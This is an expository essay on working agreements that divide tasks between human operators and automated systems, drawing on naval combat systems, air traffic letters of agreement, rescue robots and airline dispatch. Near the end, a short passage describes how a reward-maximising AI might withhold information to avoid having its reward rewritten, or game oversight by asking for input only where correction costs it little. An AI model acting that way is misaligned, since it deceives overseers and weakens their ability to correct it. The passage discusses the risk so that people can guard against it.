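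The comparison tests adaptive automation as a whole and can't isolate the effect of the working agreement. The adaptive runs differed from the others in at least two ways: the computer could go above CONSENT, and a trigger changed the level. Either difference could explain the gain, even if the bounds had no effect. To find out what the agreement adds, researchers would need to compare two groups using the same software and triggers, with only one group able to set bounds in advance. A third group with the level fixed above CONSENT would show whether the automation needs to adapt at all.

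The officers' comments are better evidence about the agreements. According to de Greef and Leveringhaus, the officers liked the division of labour, especially under time pressure, and were relieved to leave the easy tracks to the computer. Some didn't fully agree with the computer's interpretation but said they understood, accepted and respected it. This could reflect good teamwork, or it could mean that officers let doubtful labels stand because checking them would take too long. The trials were too small to show which was more common.

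Neerincx notes that the computer sometimes overruled officers after they had already made a decision, a fault that bears directly on the purpose of the bounds. He lists it among the bugs, so it was unintended, but it shows that any navy relying on bounds has to test whether the software keeps to them.

The trials also left the lower limit on automation largely untested. De Greef and Arciszewski were studying how the system performed under high workload, and all four scenarios kept the officers busy. A naval watch lasts eight hours, much of which may be quiet. According to Neerincx's slides, a lower level of automation in quiet periods keeps an officer engaged and helps her notice things in time, but a busy 20-minute scenario can't confirm this.

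### Responsibility for what the computer does

De Greef and Leveringhaus argue that a system of this kind can help to keep military operators responsible for what their machines do. They are responding to the worry that highly automated weapons create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does something terrible and it is unclear who is responsible.

De Greef and Leveringhaus start from the Nuremberg trials, after which soldiers could no longer excuse a crime merely by showing that they had followed orders. A soldier also has to show that the order seemed legitimate on the facts available and that there was no way to avoid carrying it out. The laws of war require combatants to attack only what a military aim makes necessary, to tell combatants from civilians, and to use no more force than the aim requires. Nobody can apply these rules without knowing the relevant facts. Operators increasingly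 get these facts through a machine that filters them, so after a strike on the wrong target an operator might say, truthfully, that the machine never showed her what she needed to know. De Greef and Leveringhaus conclude that engineers have a duty to build systems that don't give operators this excuse.

They think the Dutch design meets the duty in two ways. The operator can check her judgement against the computer's separate record, which may also alert her to a fact she has missed. The working agreement gives easy work to the computer, which lowers her stress and leaves her more attention for the hard cases. She remains responsible for the terms of the agreement, even when the computer acts at a high level of automation.

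The argument is strongest for CONSENT, where the officer makes every judgement herself and the computer points out possible mistakes. It is much weaker for SYSTEM, where the computer writes in her record without telling her and she may never learn the facts. She is responsible for those tracks only because she agreed to the terms.

If the navy told the officer how often the software mislabels airliners and she still chose SYSTEM, she can reasonably be asked to defend the choice, but without that information she had little basis for choosing anything. De Greef and Leveringhaus acknowledge that responsibility for the agreement's terms raises questions of foresight and negligence, and they leave those questions open.

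Other writers doubt that one person should carry so much of the responsibility. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) argues that battlefields and AI are too unpredictable for individuals to make reliable judgements quickly enough. In its example, a drone clearing a room classes someone as a combatant and kills them in a split second. A commander can't always step in before such a mistake, so the paper considers it unfair to hold the commander or user fully responsible and argues that institutions should take on part of the burden. *Tools of war and virtue* (2023) adds that moral obligations can change as an operation grows in scale, and that a single operator may not see enough of the operation to notice.

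Under a working agreement, the officer sets her terms in advance, so she has time to think instead of having to decide in a split second. But she has to foresee in harbour what might go wrong at sea, and she didn't choose the software, the size of the crew or, probably, the rules of the mission. The case for sharing responsibility therefore seems right, and it is compatible with working agreements. A written agreement could even help if it recorded who set each limit and what they knew about the software at the time.

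This fits a broader view of "meaningful human control", the principle that people should keep control over moral decisions such as the use of force. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says several people exercise this control over time, both in advance and during operations. Setting bounds is control in advance. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025) points out that the principle still has no legally binding version, and that it is still unclear how to turn it into verifiable design requirements. An inspector can at least verify an upper bound by searching the logs for labels the computer had no authority to write, but the logs wouldn't show whether the officer understood what was happening around her ship.

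### Mixed levels for uncrewed boats

Later work at TNO moved from labelling tracks to planning. *IMMENS* (Barnhoorn, Rakhorst-Oudendijk and colleagues, 2022) describes a concept for future Dutch warships in which the software proposes plans for the whole ship and people make the final decision. The crew can set constraints that the software must follow. They can also start a "play", a template for a complex job such as a medical evacuation by helicopter, and adjust its details or accept the software's suggestions. The crew will have trained with the same plays, so they know roughly what the software will do.

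In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn and colleagues (2026) returned to the question of levels for a fleet of uncrewed boats. Two naval experts first tried the designs that delegate only tasks or only goals, in a scenario that escalated from low urgency to an acute threat. The experts saw strengths in each and had no clear favourite.

The researchers therefore designed a third interface that combined the two and tried it on two more experts, who preferred different levels of automation for different stages of a decision. The preference for mixed levels thus comes from four people's opinions of prototypes, and none of the four compared all three designs. Van Tuijn and colleagues say they have not yet fully evaluated their claims for the mixed design.

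In the mixed design, the software gathers and filters the sensor data and offers a first interpretation with its reasons, which the operator can check against the unfiltered data. The software then ranks the possible actions, and she can pick one or add her own. Routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, start automatically, and she can override them afterwards where physically possible. Actions that are critical to safety or could escalate a conflict need human approval. One drawback the researchers list is mode confusion, in which an operator loses track of whether she or the software is in charge of an action.

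The crew can choose between automatic and human-approved execution before a mission. They can also lock a critical task to human approval, so that nobody can switch it to automatic during the mission. The lock sets an upper limit on the task's level of automation and prevents the crew from hastily raising it under pressure.

"Human-approved execution" is weaker than it sounds, however, because Van Tuijn and colleagues define it so that the software may act either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. With the countdown, the software acts unless someone vetoes the action, so a crew that wants a person to approve every safety-critical action would also have to rule out the countdown.

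## Air traffic letters of agreement as a model

A letter of agreement is a written arrangement between two air traffic control units on how they will pass aircraft to each other. Each unit controls its own block of airspace, so a flight that crosses the boundary between them changes controllers. The two controllers may work in different countries and never have met. A typical case is ICAO's *Draft letter of operational agreement between Rochambeau ACC/Piarco ACC*, which covers traffic crossing between the control centres at Cayenne in French Guiana and Piarco in Trinidad. (ICAO is the UN's civil aviation agency.)

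A 2017 paper by US Navy researchers on a design pattern for working agreements cites air traffic letters of agreement, including one from 1990 between the Los Angeles control centre and the approach controllers at Tijuana in Mexico.

### What a letter contains

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a letter of agreement for any procedure that needs the cooperation of more than one facility or organisation, according to *Section 1. Introduction* of its manual for controllers. The rules for writing these letters are in the FAA's *Section 3. Letters of Agreement (LOA)*. The other party can be an airport manager, a rocket launch site or the organisers of a balloon festival, as well as another control unit.

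Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, publishes a template with blanks for the units to fill in. *Common Format Letter of Agreement between ATS Units* (Cojocariu, 2019) sets out the template's contents. The main ones follow.

| Part | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Area | The sideways and vertical limits of each unit's airspace, and the zone beyond the boundary that its controllers need to know |
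| Responsibilities | Which unit serves each area, and which one alerts the rescue services |
| Handover points | Where control passes, and when the pilot changes radio frequency |
| Default procedures | The routes and heights for crossing traffic, and the flight details the units send each other |
| Exceptions | How to request a departure from the defaults, and who may change them temporarily |
| Dates and signatures | When the letter takes effect, which letter it replaces, who signed it and how much notice a party must give to cancel it |

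Control of an aircraft normally passes at the boundary. Eurocontrol recommends that the pilot change frequency before the boundary, so for a while he is talking to a controller who isn't yet in charge of the aircraft. During that interval the sending unit can grant a "release", which lets the receiving controller climb, descend or turn the aircraft early. A release for a turn allows at most 45 degrees. Unless the units agree otherwise, the sending unit remains responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of traffic the receiving unit doesn't know about. Similarly, an operator who lets a computer label airliners on her behalf hands over a limited power to act and remains responsible for the result.

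The template also defines how binding its verbs are. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a preference, "may" an option and "will" an intention. A working agreement could usefully do the same, to make clear whether a computer must flag an airliner leaving its lane or only has the option to.

The FAA confines each letter to one subject, while Eurocontrol's template covers all arrangements between two units in one letter with annexes. Short letters are easier to revise, but controllers have more of them to look up. The FAA also requires managers to review letters at least once a year and to choose a starting date that leaves staff time to learn the terms. Software designers could easily overlook the rule about starting dates, because a changed setting can take effect before the people who work with it have heard about it.

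### A silent handover

When controllers hand over an aircraft by phone, the sending controller keeps it on their own frequency until the receiving controller agrees to take responsibility. The Eurocontrol template also has a clause for "silent transfer of control", which lets controllers skip the call when traffic is orderly.

On published routes, the clause requires successive aircraft to be separated by a minimum distance, which the units choose, and the gap to be constant or growing. Suppose the units choose ten nautical miles, and two airliners approach the boundary 12 miles apart. If the one in front is flying at 480 knots and the one behind at 450, the gap is growing and the sending controller can hand over both without calling. If the speeds are reversed, the gap shrinks by half a mile a minute and will fall below ten miles after four minutes. The sending controller then has to call,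 even though the aircraft are still far enough apart. Requiring a steady or growing gap spares the receiving controller a problem that began in another controller's airspace.

Controllers may stop phoning each other only if several other terms are also in place. The receiving controller must already have up-to-date details of the flight, and the radar coverage of the two units should overlap by 30 nautical miles. The controllers also need a direct line that connects them within two seconds 99 percent of the time.

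The sending controller must report any instruction on height, speed or direction that changes how the aircraft will arrive. The receiving controller can end silent handovers at any time, normally after an agreed notice period. If the conditions no longer hold, both controllers go back to handing over aircraft by phone until the problem is over.

After the pilot changes frequency, the receiving unit doesn't confirm contact unless the sending unit asks. It calls the sending unit only if the pilot fails to make contact as expected. Silence therefore means that all is well, as it does when the Dutch naval computer labels airliners at its SYSTEM level. This saves a lot of talk, but it depends on the receiving controller noticing that a pilot hasn't called. The sending unit can't tell from silence whether the receiving controller has the flight under control or has overlooked it.

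The FAA gives a filled-in example that avoids this weakness. It is an internal directive for sectors of airspace, not a letter between separate units, and it covers aircraft flying from El Paso to Roswell that want to cruise at 28,000 feet or above:

1. The controller of sector 20 clears the aircraft to 27,000 feet and offers it on screen to sector 63.
2. Sector 63 accepts it, enters an altitude in the aircraft's on-screen data and offers it to sector 23.
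3. When the controller of sector 20 sees both the altitude and the offer, he clears the aircraft to the new altitude.
4. When he sees that sector 23 has accepted, he tells the pilot to change to that sector's frequency.

The pilot never speaks to sector 63, and no controller has to phone another. The controller of sector 20 waits for a visible sign before he acts and does not treat silence as agreement. If anyone departs from the sequence, the procedure no longer applies to that aircraft and the controllers must coordinate by voice. Designers could copy this rule by having the computer stop following the shortcut and prompt the operator when a case doesn't fit the agreement.

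### The US Navy's design pattern

The architect Christopher Alexander developed design patterns for buildings and towns in the 1970s, and programmers adopted them in the 1990s. An entry usually gives the pattern's name, the recurring problem, the core of a solution, and the good and bad consequences of using it.

Two of the Navy researchers had outlined a pattern for working agreements in 2016 while developing the Task Manager, part of a system called IMPACT that was meant to let a few people command many teams of uncrewed vehicles. The Task Manager detects jobs, for instance by scanning chat messages for certain phrases, and assigns each one to a person, a program or a mixed team. The working agreement sets how much authority the Task Manager has over these assignments, which users can also change by hand.

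The researchers gave two reasons for having an agreement. A user who knows the rules for assigning tasks can predict what the software will do, and the researchers believe this will increase her trust. The agreement also gives her a say in decisions that the software would otherwise make from its own models and sensor data.

The pattern is meant for cases where two parties have to cooperate but reach decisions in different ways. Suppose the Task Manager would assign a set of photographs to a program because of its good record, while the officer wants to check them herself because she knows the harbour. An agreement settles who gets such photographs before any arrive. To build an agreement, designers need a set of terms that both the user and the software can consult, and a screen for editing them. They also have to divide the work into tasks and subtasks so that the terms refer to something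 definite.

The researchers suggested measuring the effect by how much work the team does and how well. These measures are reasonable but indirect, because they also depend on the skill of the people and the quality of the software. Experimenters could test the claim about predictability more directly by pausing the work, asking users who will get the next task, and comparing their answers with what the software then does.

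The 2016 sketch lists no drawbacks of working agreements, but it pairs them with a pattern called "ultimate override", in which the user takes full control and the agreement no longer applies. The researchers recommended an override when law or ethics requires a human to be responsible, and when the software's models are known to be inadequate, which shows where they thought agreements would fall short. They also warned that having an override might lead people to trust the software too little. In 2017 they added that no single approach was likely to suit every adaptive system.

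Another risk of letting users write their preferences into an agreement is that an officer who distrusts a program may keep a task for herself long after the program has become better at it than she is. A yearly review like the FAA's would at least make her look again at the term that assigns her the task.

### What doesn't carry over from people to machines

Much of a letter of agreement transfers easily to a machine, including default procedures, the conditions for using them and a fallback for when those conditions fail. The parts that rely on a human at the other end are harder to transfer.

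Letters of agreement don't cover every situation, and Cojocariu expects a controller who has to depart from the procedures to use "best judgement" to keep traffic safe and efficient. This works because both controllers know the purpose of the terms. If a thunderstorm blocks the usual route, each can make a fair guess at what the other will do. Software that follows fixed rules can't reason from their purpose, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do when no rule fits. A language model can interpret a vague term, often sensibly, but the operator can't be sure beforehand how it will interpret it. That undermines predictability, which was the reason the Navy researchers wanted an agreement.

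A human unit can also object to a letter by refusing to sign it, cancelling it after giving notice, or asking for a change. In ICAO's *Review of the Letter of Operational Agreement* (2015), the French authorities in the Caribbean and French Guiana proposed amending the letter between Cayenne and the neighbouring Atlántico centre because Cayenne was introducing night routes. A receiving unit can refuse a single flight, provided it states the conditions on which it would accept the aircraft.

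Programmers can build this kind of refusal into a machine. A naval computer could decline to identify an aircraft on poor radar data and report what further readings it needs. It is much harder to replace the objections a unit raises during negotiation, when people who know their own limits keep bad clauses out of the letter. With software, the engineers who tested it have to raise those objections, so they should help draft the terms.

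Letters can also settle who pays for mistakes. At some airports, vehicles without radios may cross certain areas without the control tower's approval. For those areas, the FAA prescribes a clause that makes each party solely liable for the negligence of its own staff. A computer can't be a party to such a clause, so the operator's organisation and the software supplier would have to sign any working agreement that divides liability in the same way.

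### Whether anyone has tested the pattern

In 2016 the Navy researchers planned experiments on how their patterns affect people and teams, but no published experiment seems to have tested the pattern for working agreements by itself.

A NATO research group, HFM-247, was studying teams of people and automation in the same period. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Shively (2017) reported to the group on work at NASA that aimed to model such teams, test the model's principles, develop a set of design patterns and build a reusable software agent. In the model, automation explains the reasoning behind its advice so that people trust it as much as it deserves. By May 2017, one simulation had produced findings and two more were under way. Shively's summary shows that design patterns were on the group's agenda, but it doesn't mention working agreements and so is no evidence that they improve performance.

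*Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, comes closest to a test. It used a computer simulation in which a first responder, a team leader and an AI agent divided tasks and exchanged information during a disaster. The participants were 11 researchers from TNO, the organisation behind the Dutch naval system, and 13 professional firefighters. The agreements tailored the agent's notifications and behaviour to each user. The thesis concludes that this probably improves team performance significantly in "value-sensitive" decisions, which depend on moral priorities, such as whom to rescue first.

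The result is encouraging, particularly because more than half the participants do this work for a living. But the others study human-agent teams professionally and may have found the agreements easier to use than most people would. The benefit may also have come from the tailoring rather than from the agreements. A firefighter who gets only the alerts she needs might do just as well if a designer had chosen them for her.

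## Agreements written as rules a machine can check

A computer program needs terms it can test against data, unlike a controller reading a letter of agreement. An instruction such as "Keep an eye on that area and tell me if anything looks wrong" has to become a list of conditions, permitted actions and required reports. The program can then check whether the agreement allows each action before taking it, and an inspector can go through the log afterwards.

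### An interaction contract for watching an area

In *Adaptive Work-Centered and Human-Aware Support Agents for Augmented Cognition in Tactical Environments* (2009), Neef, van Maanen and colleagues at TNO proposed that operators in a military command centre write such terms themselves. Operators would create software helpers, called support agents, whenever they needed them. An operator would describe the task, set up an "interaction contract" and then start the agent. The contract sets out how far the agent may act alone, what it must report and how the two divide the work.

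The task description contains the objective, the conditions for starting and stopping, and whatever must be true before and after the task. The operator can specify a task without writing code. She could mark an area on her map and pick a job from a list, such as watching the area for suspect tracks, and the software would translate her choices into rules.

The paper's example is an agent that watches an area for contacts, meaning anything the sensors pick up there. Its contract covers three tasks.

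| Task | When the agent may do it | What it must report |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the area | Always | Nothing |
| Classify a contact | Always | A warning if the contact is suspect |
| React to a suspect contact by activating countermeasures | Only when the operator's workload is above a threshold | The action |

A separate threshold, presumably a lower one, obliges the agent to warn the operator that her workload is high.

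Suppose the operator's workload is measured from 0 to 100, with an overload warning at 60 and permission for the agent to react at 80. At a workload of 40, the agent classifies a contact as suspect and only warns the operator about it. At 70, it also warns her that she is getting overloaded. At 85, it may activate countermeasures and must notify her if it does.

The task description requires the agent to react to every suspect contact, and the contract determines whether it may. Because the two are separate, an operator who wants a more cautious agent can edit the contract without changing the task description.

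The weak point of this contract is that it lets the agent act on its own just when the operator is least able to check it. The agent notifies her, but on a screen she is already struggling to keep up with. The estimate of her workload may also be wrong. Neef and colleagues planned an experiment that would estimate workload from the time an operator takes to classify a contact. This is close to the response-time measure that de Greef and Arciszewski had found inadequate by itself. An operator who spent a long time on one difficult contact could unintentionally permit the agent to use countermeasures.

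Another of the paper's sample rules is safer: when the operator's workload is high, the agent may only propose taking over a contact. A companion rule requires the agent to accept whenever the operator asks it to take over. The operator decides on every transfer, but she has to answer proposals while she is overloaded. Waiting for her answer seems worthwhile for countermeasures that could hurt someone, unless the threat leaves no time for it.

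Neef and colleagues also describe agents that watch the operator. One compares her actions with those of the agent monitoring the area. If they differ by more than a set amount, it informs her and assigns contacts to the monitoring agent. It may also create new agents to take on work. Neef and colleagues require each new agent to keep to the contract between the operator and the agent that created it, so an agent barred from using countermeasures cannot create a helper that is allowed to use them.

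The paper proposes an experiment but reports no results. A commander would defend an airport with mobile guards. Sensors would show people's movements but not their intentions, so the commander would have to decide whom to suspect and whom the guards should intercept. The researchers planned to make the job harder by adding people, speeding them up or giving them less direct routes. They expected operators to rely on the area-watching agents when there were many people to follow, and possibly more on attention support when the routes were hard to interpret.

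Neef and colleagues believe that an operator who creates an agent herself is less likely to be surprised by it. This is plausible for two or three agents, but with twenty she would have to remember twenty sets of terms. They acknowledge that their approach moves design work from the engineer to the operator, and that managing many agents will take up some of the attention the agents are supposed to save.

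### Permission, obligation and prohibition

The contract's "allowed" and "required" are basic concepts in deontic logic, the logic of what someone may, must or must not do. Logicians write P for permission, O for obligation and F for prohibition. In the standard version, each can be defined in terms of either of the others. For example, an action is forbidden if the agent is obliged not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden.

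Take the rule about countermeasures. In words, the agent may react to a suspect contact if, and only if, the operator's workload is above the threshold. In symbols, with W for the workload and θ for the threshold:

P(react) ↔ W > θ

The double arrow means "if and only if". Neef and colleagues' sample code uses only "if". It lets the agent react when the workload is above the threshold, but doesn't specify whether the agent may react at a lower workload. A person would assume it may not, but a program needs either the double arrow or a general rule that the contract forbids whatever it doesn't allow. The general rule matters more than any single term because it covers the cases nobody thought to write about. Permission rules for language-model agents need a default for the same reason.

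In the reasoning model that Neef and colleagues adopted, an obligation gives the agent a goal to pursue, while a permission only adds to its beliefs about what it may do. An operator who needs the agent to act in an emergency therefore has to give it the task as well as the permission.

Small slips in wording also matter more than they would between people, because a program follows a rule literally even where a human colleague would understand what was meant. The sample code ties the agent's duty to notify the operator to her workload, so the agent must notify her as soon as her workload passes the threshold, even if it has done nothing. The researchers clearly meant that the agent should report what it does.

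Prohibitions are the easiest rules to enforce, because the software can block the forbidden command. An obligation needs a deadline before anyone can check it. If the agent must warn the operator about a suspect contact within five seconds, the software can detect a breach once that time passes without a warning. With no time limit, the agent never breaks the rule, because it could always send the warning later.

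A program can also search the rules for contradictions before the work begins. One rule might require a robot to report every casualty by radio, while another forbids it to transmit near explosives. They conflict only when the robot finds a casualty near explosives, a case the rule writers may never have considered. Ten true-or-false conditions give 1,024 combinations, which a person would probably never work through but a computer can check immediately.

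As with PACT, a program that follows its rules can still misjudge the situation. The log can show that the program warned the operator about every contact it classified as suspect, but not that it classified every dangerous contact as suspect.

### Work agreements for robots and drones

Dutch researchers later applied similar rules to robots that help rescue teams. In *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018) looked for the smallest set of concepts that could express such agreements flexibly enough, and settled on six. The right-hand column gives an invented example of a robot searching a damaged factory.

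| Concept | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | The party that owes the action | The robot |
| Creditor | The party to whom it owes the action | The team leader |
| Antecedent | The condition that makes the action due | The robot detects a dangerous level of gas |
| Consequent | The action | It warns everyone nearby within five seconds |
| Lifespan | How long the agreement lasts | Until the team leaves the building |
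| Acceptance | Whether the parties have agreed to the terms | The team leader confirms them before the robot goes in |

A person can be the debtor too. The team leader might commit to answering the robot within a minute when it asks whether to enter a room. The robot can't make her answer, but its software can detect that the minute has passed, remind her and then follow a default.

Acceptance is a useful addition to Neef and colleagues' scheme because several people may draft rules for the same robot in a disaster, and the software needs a record of which rules are in force. A robot's acceptance can only mean that its software has loaded the terms and can carry them out, whereas the team leader's should mean that she has read them.

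The researchers built the framework into TRADR, a European project on teams of people and robots for disaster response. Mioch and colleagues report that the robot adapted its behaviour as intended, and that they refined the framework based on the tests. *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)* (Kruijff-Korbayova, Racioppa and colleagues, 2018) describes the software around the framework, which the project evaluated in its exercise. The software tracks who has each task and how far it has progressed. The agreements depend on this information, because a robot can follow a rule such as "if the firefighter has finished searching the room, the robot may enter" only if it can tell whether she has finished.

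Like the PACT demonstration, these tests show that the rules can run, but they don't show whether the people on the team would remember the terms under stress.

TNO's SAIL (Social Artificial Intelligence Layer) puts the teamwork functions in software that sits between people and existing autonomous machines, such as a group of drones. Engineers can therefore add a work agreement without rebuilding the drones, and can use the same agreement with drones from different makers. But the layer can enforce only what it can observe and control. If an agreement forbids flying over crowds and the drones report only their positions, someone has to supply a map of the crowds and keep it up to date. A drone that loses contact with the layer also loses access to the agreement's terms, unless it carries a copy.

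The best-documented user study of these agreements is a Radboud University thesis, *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*. Its 24 participants included 13 firefighters, five from one brigade and eight from another. In the study's scenario, a change in the weather puts a firefighter in danger. Three kinds of agreement specified whom the AI agent should notify, what form the notification should take, and whether a robot should take over the task.

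Much of the evidence consists of participants' ratings of how far they agreed with statements about the scenario, the agreements and the agent's behaviour, including whether the behaviour was likely to lead to good decisions. Firefighters are well placed to judge whether a scenario is realistic and whether an alert would help them. But their expectation that a team would perform better is a forecast, and nobody in the study had to act on an alert at a real fire. The thesis therefore supports the choice of the agreements' terms better than it supports the size of any benefit.

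### Requesting an exception under COMPACT

The Dutch agreements mostly specify what a machine should do when a foreseen condition arises. COMPACT, a British system that came after the fighter pilot's PACT, also handles requests to depart from the rules. The system, described by Thomas, Cottrell and Grabham in 2018, checks proposed actions against policies (standing rules about what a machine may do) and can negotiate an exception when a policy blocks an action.

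One of its use cases is a request to enter airspace, which can go ahead only if certain preconditions hold. The approver can attach restrictions to the permission, but only restrictions the aircraft can handle. Each way the request can fail has its own named outcome.

An invented example shows the purpose of the subset rule. Suppose an aircraft can stay below a given height, keep out of a marked circle and leave by a given time. The approver grants entry on condition that it stays below 3,000 feet and leaves within twenty minutes. The software can check this as a relation between sets:

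{height limit, time limit} ⊆ {height limit, marked circle, time limit}

Everything on the left also appears on the right, so the aircraft can accept. If the approver also required the aircraft to follow a controller's spoken instructions, the test would fail. Without such a test, the aircraft might enter under terms it was certain to break.

The sets in the example contain only kinds of restriction, but a practical check would also need numbers. An aircraft that can stay below 3,000 feet may not be able to stay safely below 200 feet.

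Giving each kind of failure its own outcome is useful because different failures call for different next steps. The names and responses below are invented for illustration.

| What goes wrong | Outcome | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A precondition doesn't hold | Not eligible | The software tells the operator which condition failed |
| The approver says no | Refused | The aircraft plans a route around the area |
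| The aircraft can't meet a restriction | Unable to comply | The software names the restriction, so that the approver can offer another |
| The approver doesn't answer in time | No reply | The aircraft stays outside |

If all four failures produced the message "denied", the operator wouldn't know whether to wait, change the route or ask for different terms. Separate names also let operators see in the log when a mission keeps failing for the same reason, which may mean that the policy needs changing.

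The rules have to allow time for negotiation. An aircraft flying at 240 knots covers four nautical miles a minute. If the approver may take three minutes to answer and the aircraft needs another minute to turn away, it has to send the request at least 16 nautical miles before the boundary. If it sends the request later and the answer is no, it may not have room to stay outside.

### The 2017 trial

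The 2017 trial of COMPACT had three military participants and one assessed run for each use case. That is enough to find out whether the system works at all and to expose some of its problems, but not to show how often those problems occur. A single run would probably miss a fault that appears in one run out of five.

Two incidents are more informative than any average from such a small trial. One operator rated the system's autonomy low because he didn't know that a policy had restricted it, so it looked less capable to him than it was. His rating therefore partly measured how well the display explained the policy.

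An operator who thinks the machine is incapable, when a policy is actually blocking it, may stop giving it work or do the job himself without realising there is a policy against it. He is also unlikely to request an exception to a policy he doesn't know about. A fairly simple remedy is that the software should report when a policy blocks an action, name the policy and show who can change it. PACT's duty to inform covered advice, feedback and failures, but a system with policies also has to explain why it hasn't acted.

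In the other, more serious incident, a faulty message led to an airspace violation. A rule checker that works correctly can still approve the wrong action if it receives wrong information. Air traffic controllers guard against this by having pilots read instructions back. Designers could similarly have the aircraft send back the boundaries, heights and times it has recorded, and keep it out of the airspace until these match the approver's copy. This would catch an error introduced in transmission, but not a wrong boundary entered by the approver, because both copies would match.

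### When nobody foresaw the case

A fair objection to writing working agreements as rules is that no set of rules will cover everything that happens. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) develops this point from the law and economics of contracts. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, which real contracts hardly ever do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward functions used to train AI systems, which score each action in each situation, are incomplete for much the same reasons.

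The people drafting an agreement don't think of every case, and covering a rare one may take more effort than it is worth. Sometimes they think of a case but have no way to check whether it has occurred. In Neef and colleagues' airport scenario, the commander would like a rule about people with hostile intentions, but the sensors record only where people walk.

Other gaps are deliberate. Parties who expect to know more later may leave a term open and plan to renegotiate it, or leave it for a court to fill in. COMPACT's exceptions are useful for the same reason. Its designers have to decide who can grant entry to closed airspace, on what terms, and what happens if the request fails, but they don't have to list every good reason for entering.

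An incomplete agreement can still be safe if the software recognises a case outside its terms, asks someone with the authority to decide, and does something harmless while it waits. In the economic research that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield review, the joint result is best when control goes to the party whose decisions on matters the agreement doesn't cover affect that result most. For an airspace request, this is probably the approver, who knows about the other traffic. In a burning building, it may be the firefighter next to the robot rather than the team leader outside.

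The right to decide is of little use without the information needed to exercise it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. The COMPACT operator didn't know about the policy, so he couldn't have asked for a change to it even if he had been entitled to.

A harmless default can also be hard to find. A program that labels aircraft can safely do nothing while it waits for an answer, but a drone that hovers while it waits drains its battery, and a ship's computer that waits during a missile attack may lose the ship. Each task therefore needs its own default, and the people who write it have to foresee how long the wait could last, which is a smaller version of the problem the default was meant to solve.

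The reply fails altogether when the software doesn't notice that anything unusual has happened. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties surely didn't intend to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. A program checking this contract would find a rule that covered either case and apply it.

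The main example, borrowed from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. It learned the job in an empty room, but now a vase is in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because nothing in its reward function concerns vases. Renegotiation wouldn't help, since the robot has no reason to ask for it. A general ban on unlisted actions wouldn't help either, because the robot is allowed to carry boxes along that path.

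A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, because her contract also contains terms implied by law and custom. She knows that breaking the vase may mean paying for the damage, losing her job or feeling ashamed. A rule against disturbing things would not be enough for the robot, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes held equipment that injured patients urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase, unless it was sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that machines will have to learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, whatever its norms are. They consider writing down all the norms no more feasible than writing a complete contract.

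Language models can now often make this kind of inference, which suggests a way to combine them with fixed rules. A model could check each permitted action and, if it seemed likely to have a result the operator wouldn't want, stop it and ask her. If the model could never permit an action the rules forbid, its mistakes would only cause delays or let through actions that the rules alone would have allowed. The operator could still rely on the fixed rules to limit what the robot may do. But too many needless questions would soon tire her, and she might start approving actions without reading the questions.

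Renegotiation therefore answers the objection well when the software can recognise the exception and someone has time to decide. Airspace requests meet both conditions because the boundary is on a map and the aircraft can ask miles ahead. Renegotiation is a poor answer for a robot in a cluttered building, where a rule can apply perfectly and still give a bad result. Narrower permissions and shorter agreements are more useful there than a better procedure for exceptions, because they limit how much the robot can do before a person reviews the terms again.

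All this assumes that the machine has no stake in the terms of the agreement. The simple rule-following agents in these systems don't, but an AI system trained to maximise a reward might. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if such a system predicts that people may rewrite its reward, it could withhold information to keep the reward unchanged. Under a working agreement, the same system might not report cases where its permissions turn out badly.

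A system's willingness to ask for human input might be a sign that its aims match the operator's. Correction would interfere more with the aims of a badly aligned system, so such a system should be less willing to ask. But a system could easily exploit a simple count of requests by asking often about matters where correction would barely affect its aims and staying silent about the rest. An operator who reviews the exceptions a machine has requested should therefore also sample the actions it took without asking.

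## Shared checklists for airline dispatchers

An airline dispatcher plans flights from the ground, follows their progress and, under US rules, shares responsibility for their safety with the captain. In the 2010s NASA studied whether dispatchers with better software could support airliners with one pilot instead of two. The work led to a working agreement in the form of a checklist, which needs no logical notation. The checklist appears on the dispatcher's screen and shows which steps are hers and which are the computer's.

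### Replacing the second pilot

Shively, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, describe a concept in which domestic flights would have one pilot on board and long flights would have two, one of them often resting in the bunk. Software would do much of the second pilot's work, such as entering data in the flight computer and helping with checklists. A dispatcher would look after many flights at once. If a flight had a problem such as an engine fire, a ground pilot would take charge of supporting it and could fly it remotely.

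Reduced crew operations are still under discussion. In *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026) distinguish two versions, one with a single pilot in the cockpit during cruise and one with a single pilot for the whole flight. They regard pilots' acceptance as a critical obstacle.

*Human-Automation Teaming* (Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, 2018) describes six NASA experiments. In the first, ten two-pilot crews flew both side by side and from separate stations. When separated, the pilots were less sure which of them was flying and whether the other had finished a step. Pilots who sit together settle such questions with a nod or a few words. The researchers then added indicators showing who had which job. In the next experiment, crews with the indicators communicated more and shared more of the information they needed for decisions.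 So the need for an explicit division of work first arose between people, as it did with air traffic control's letters of agreement.

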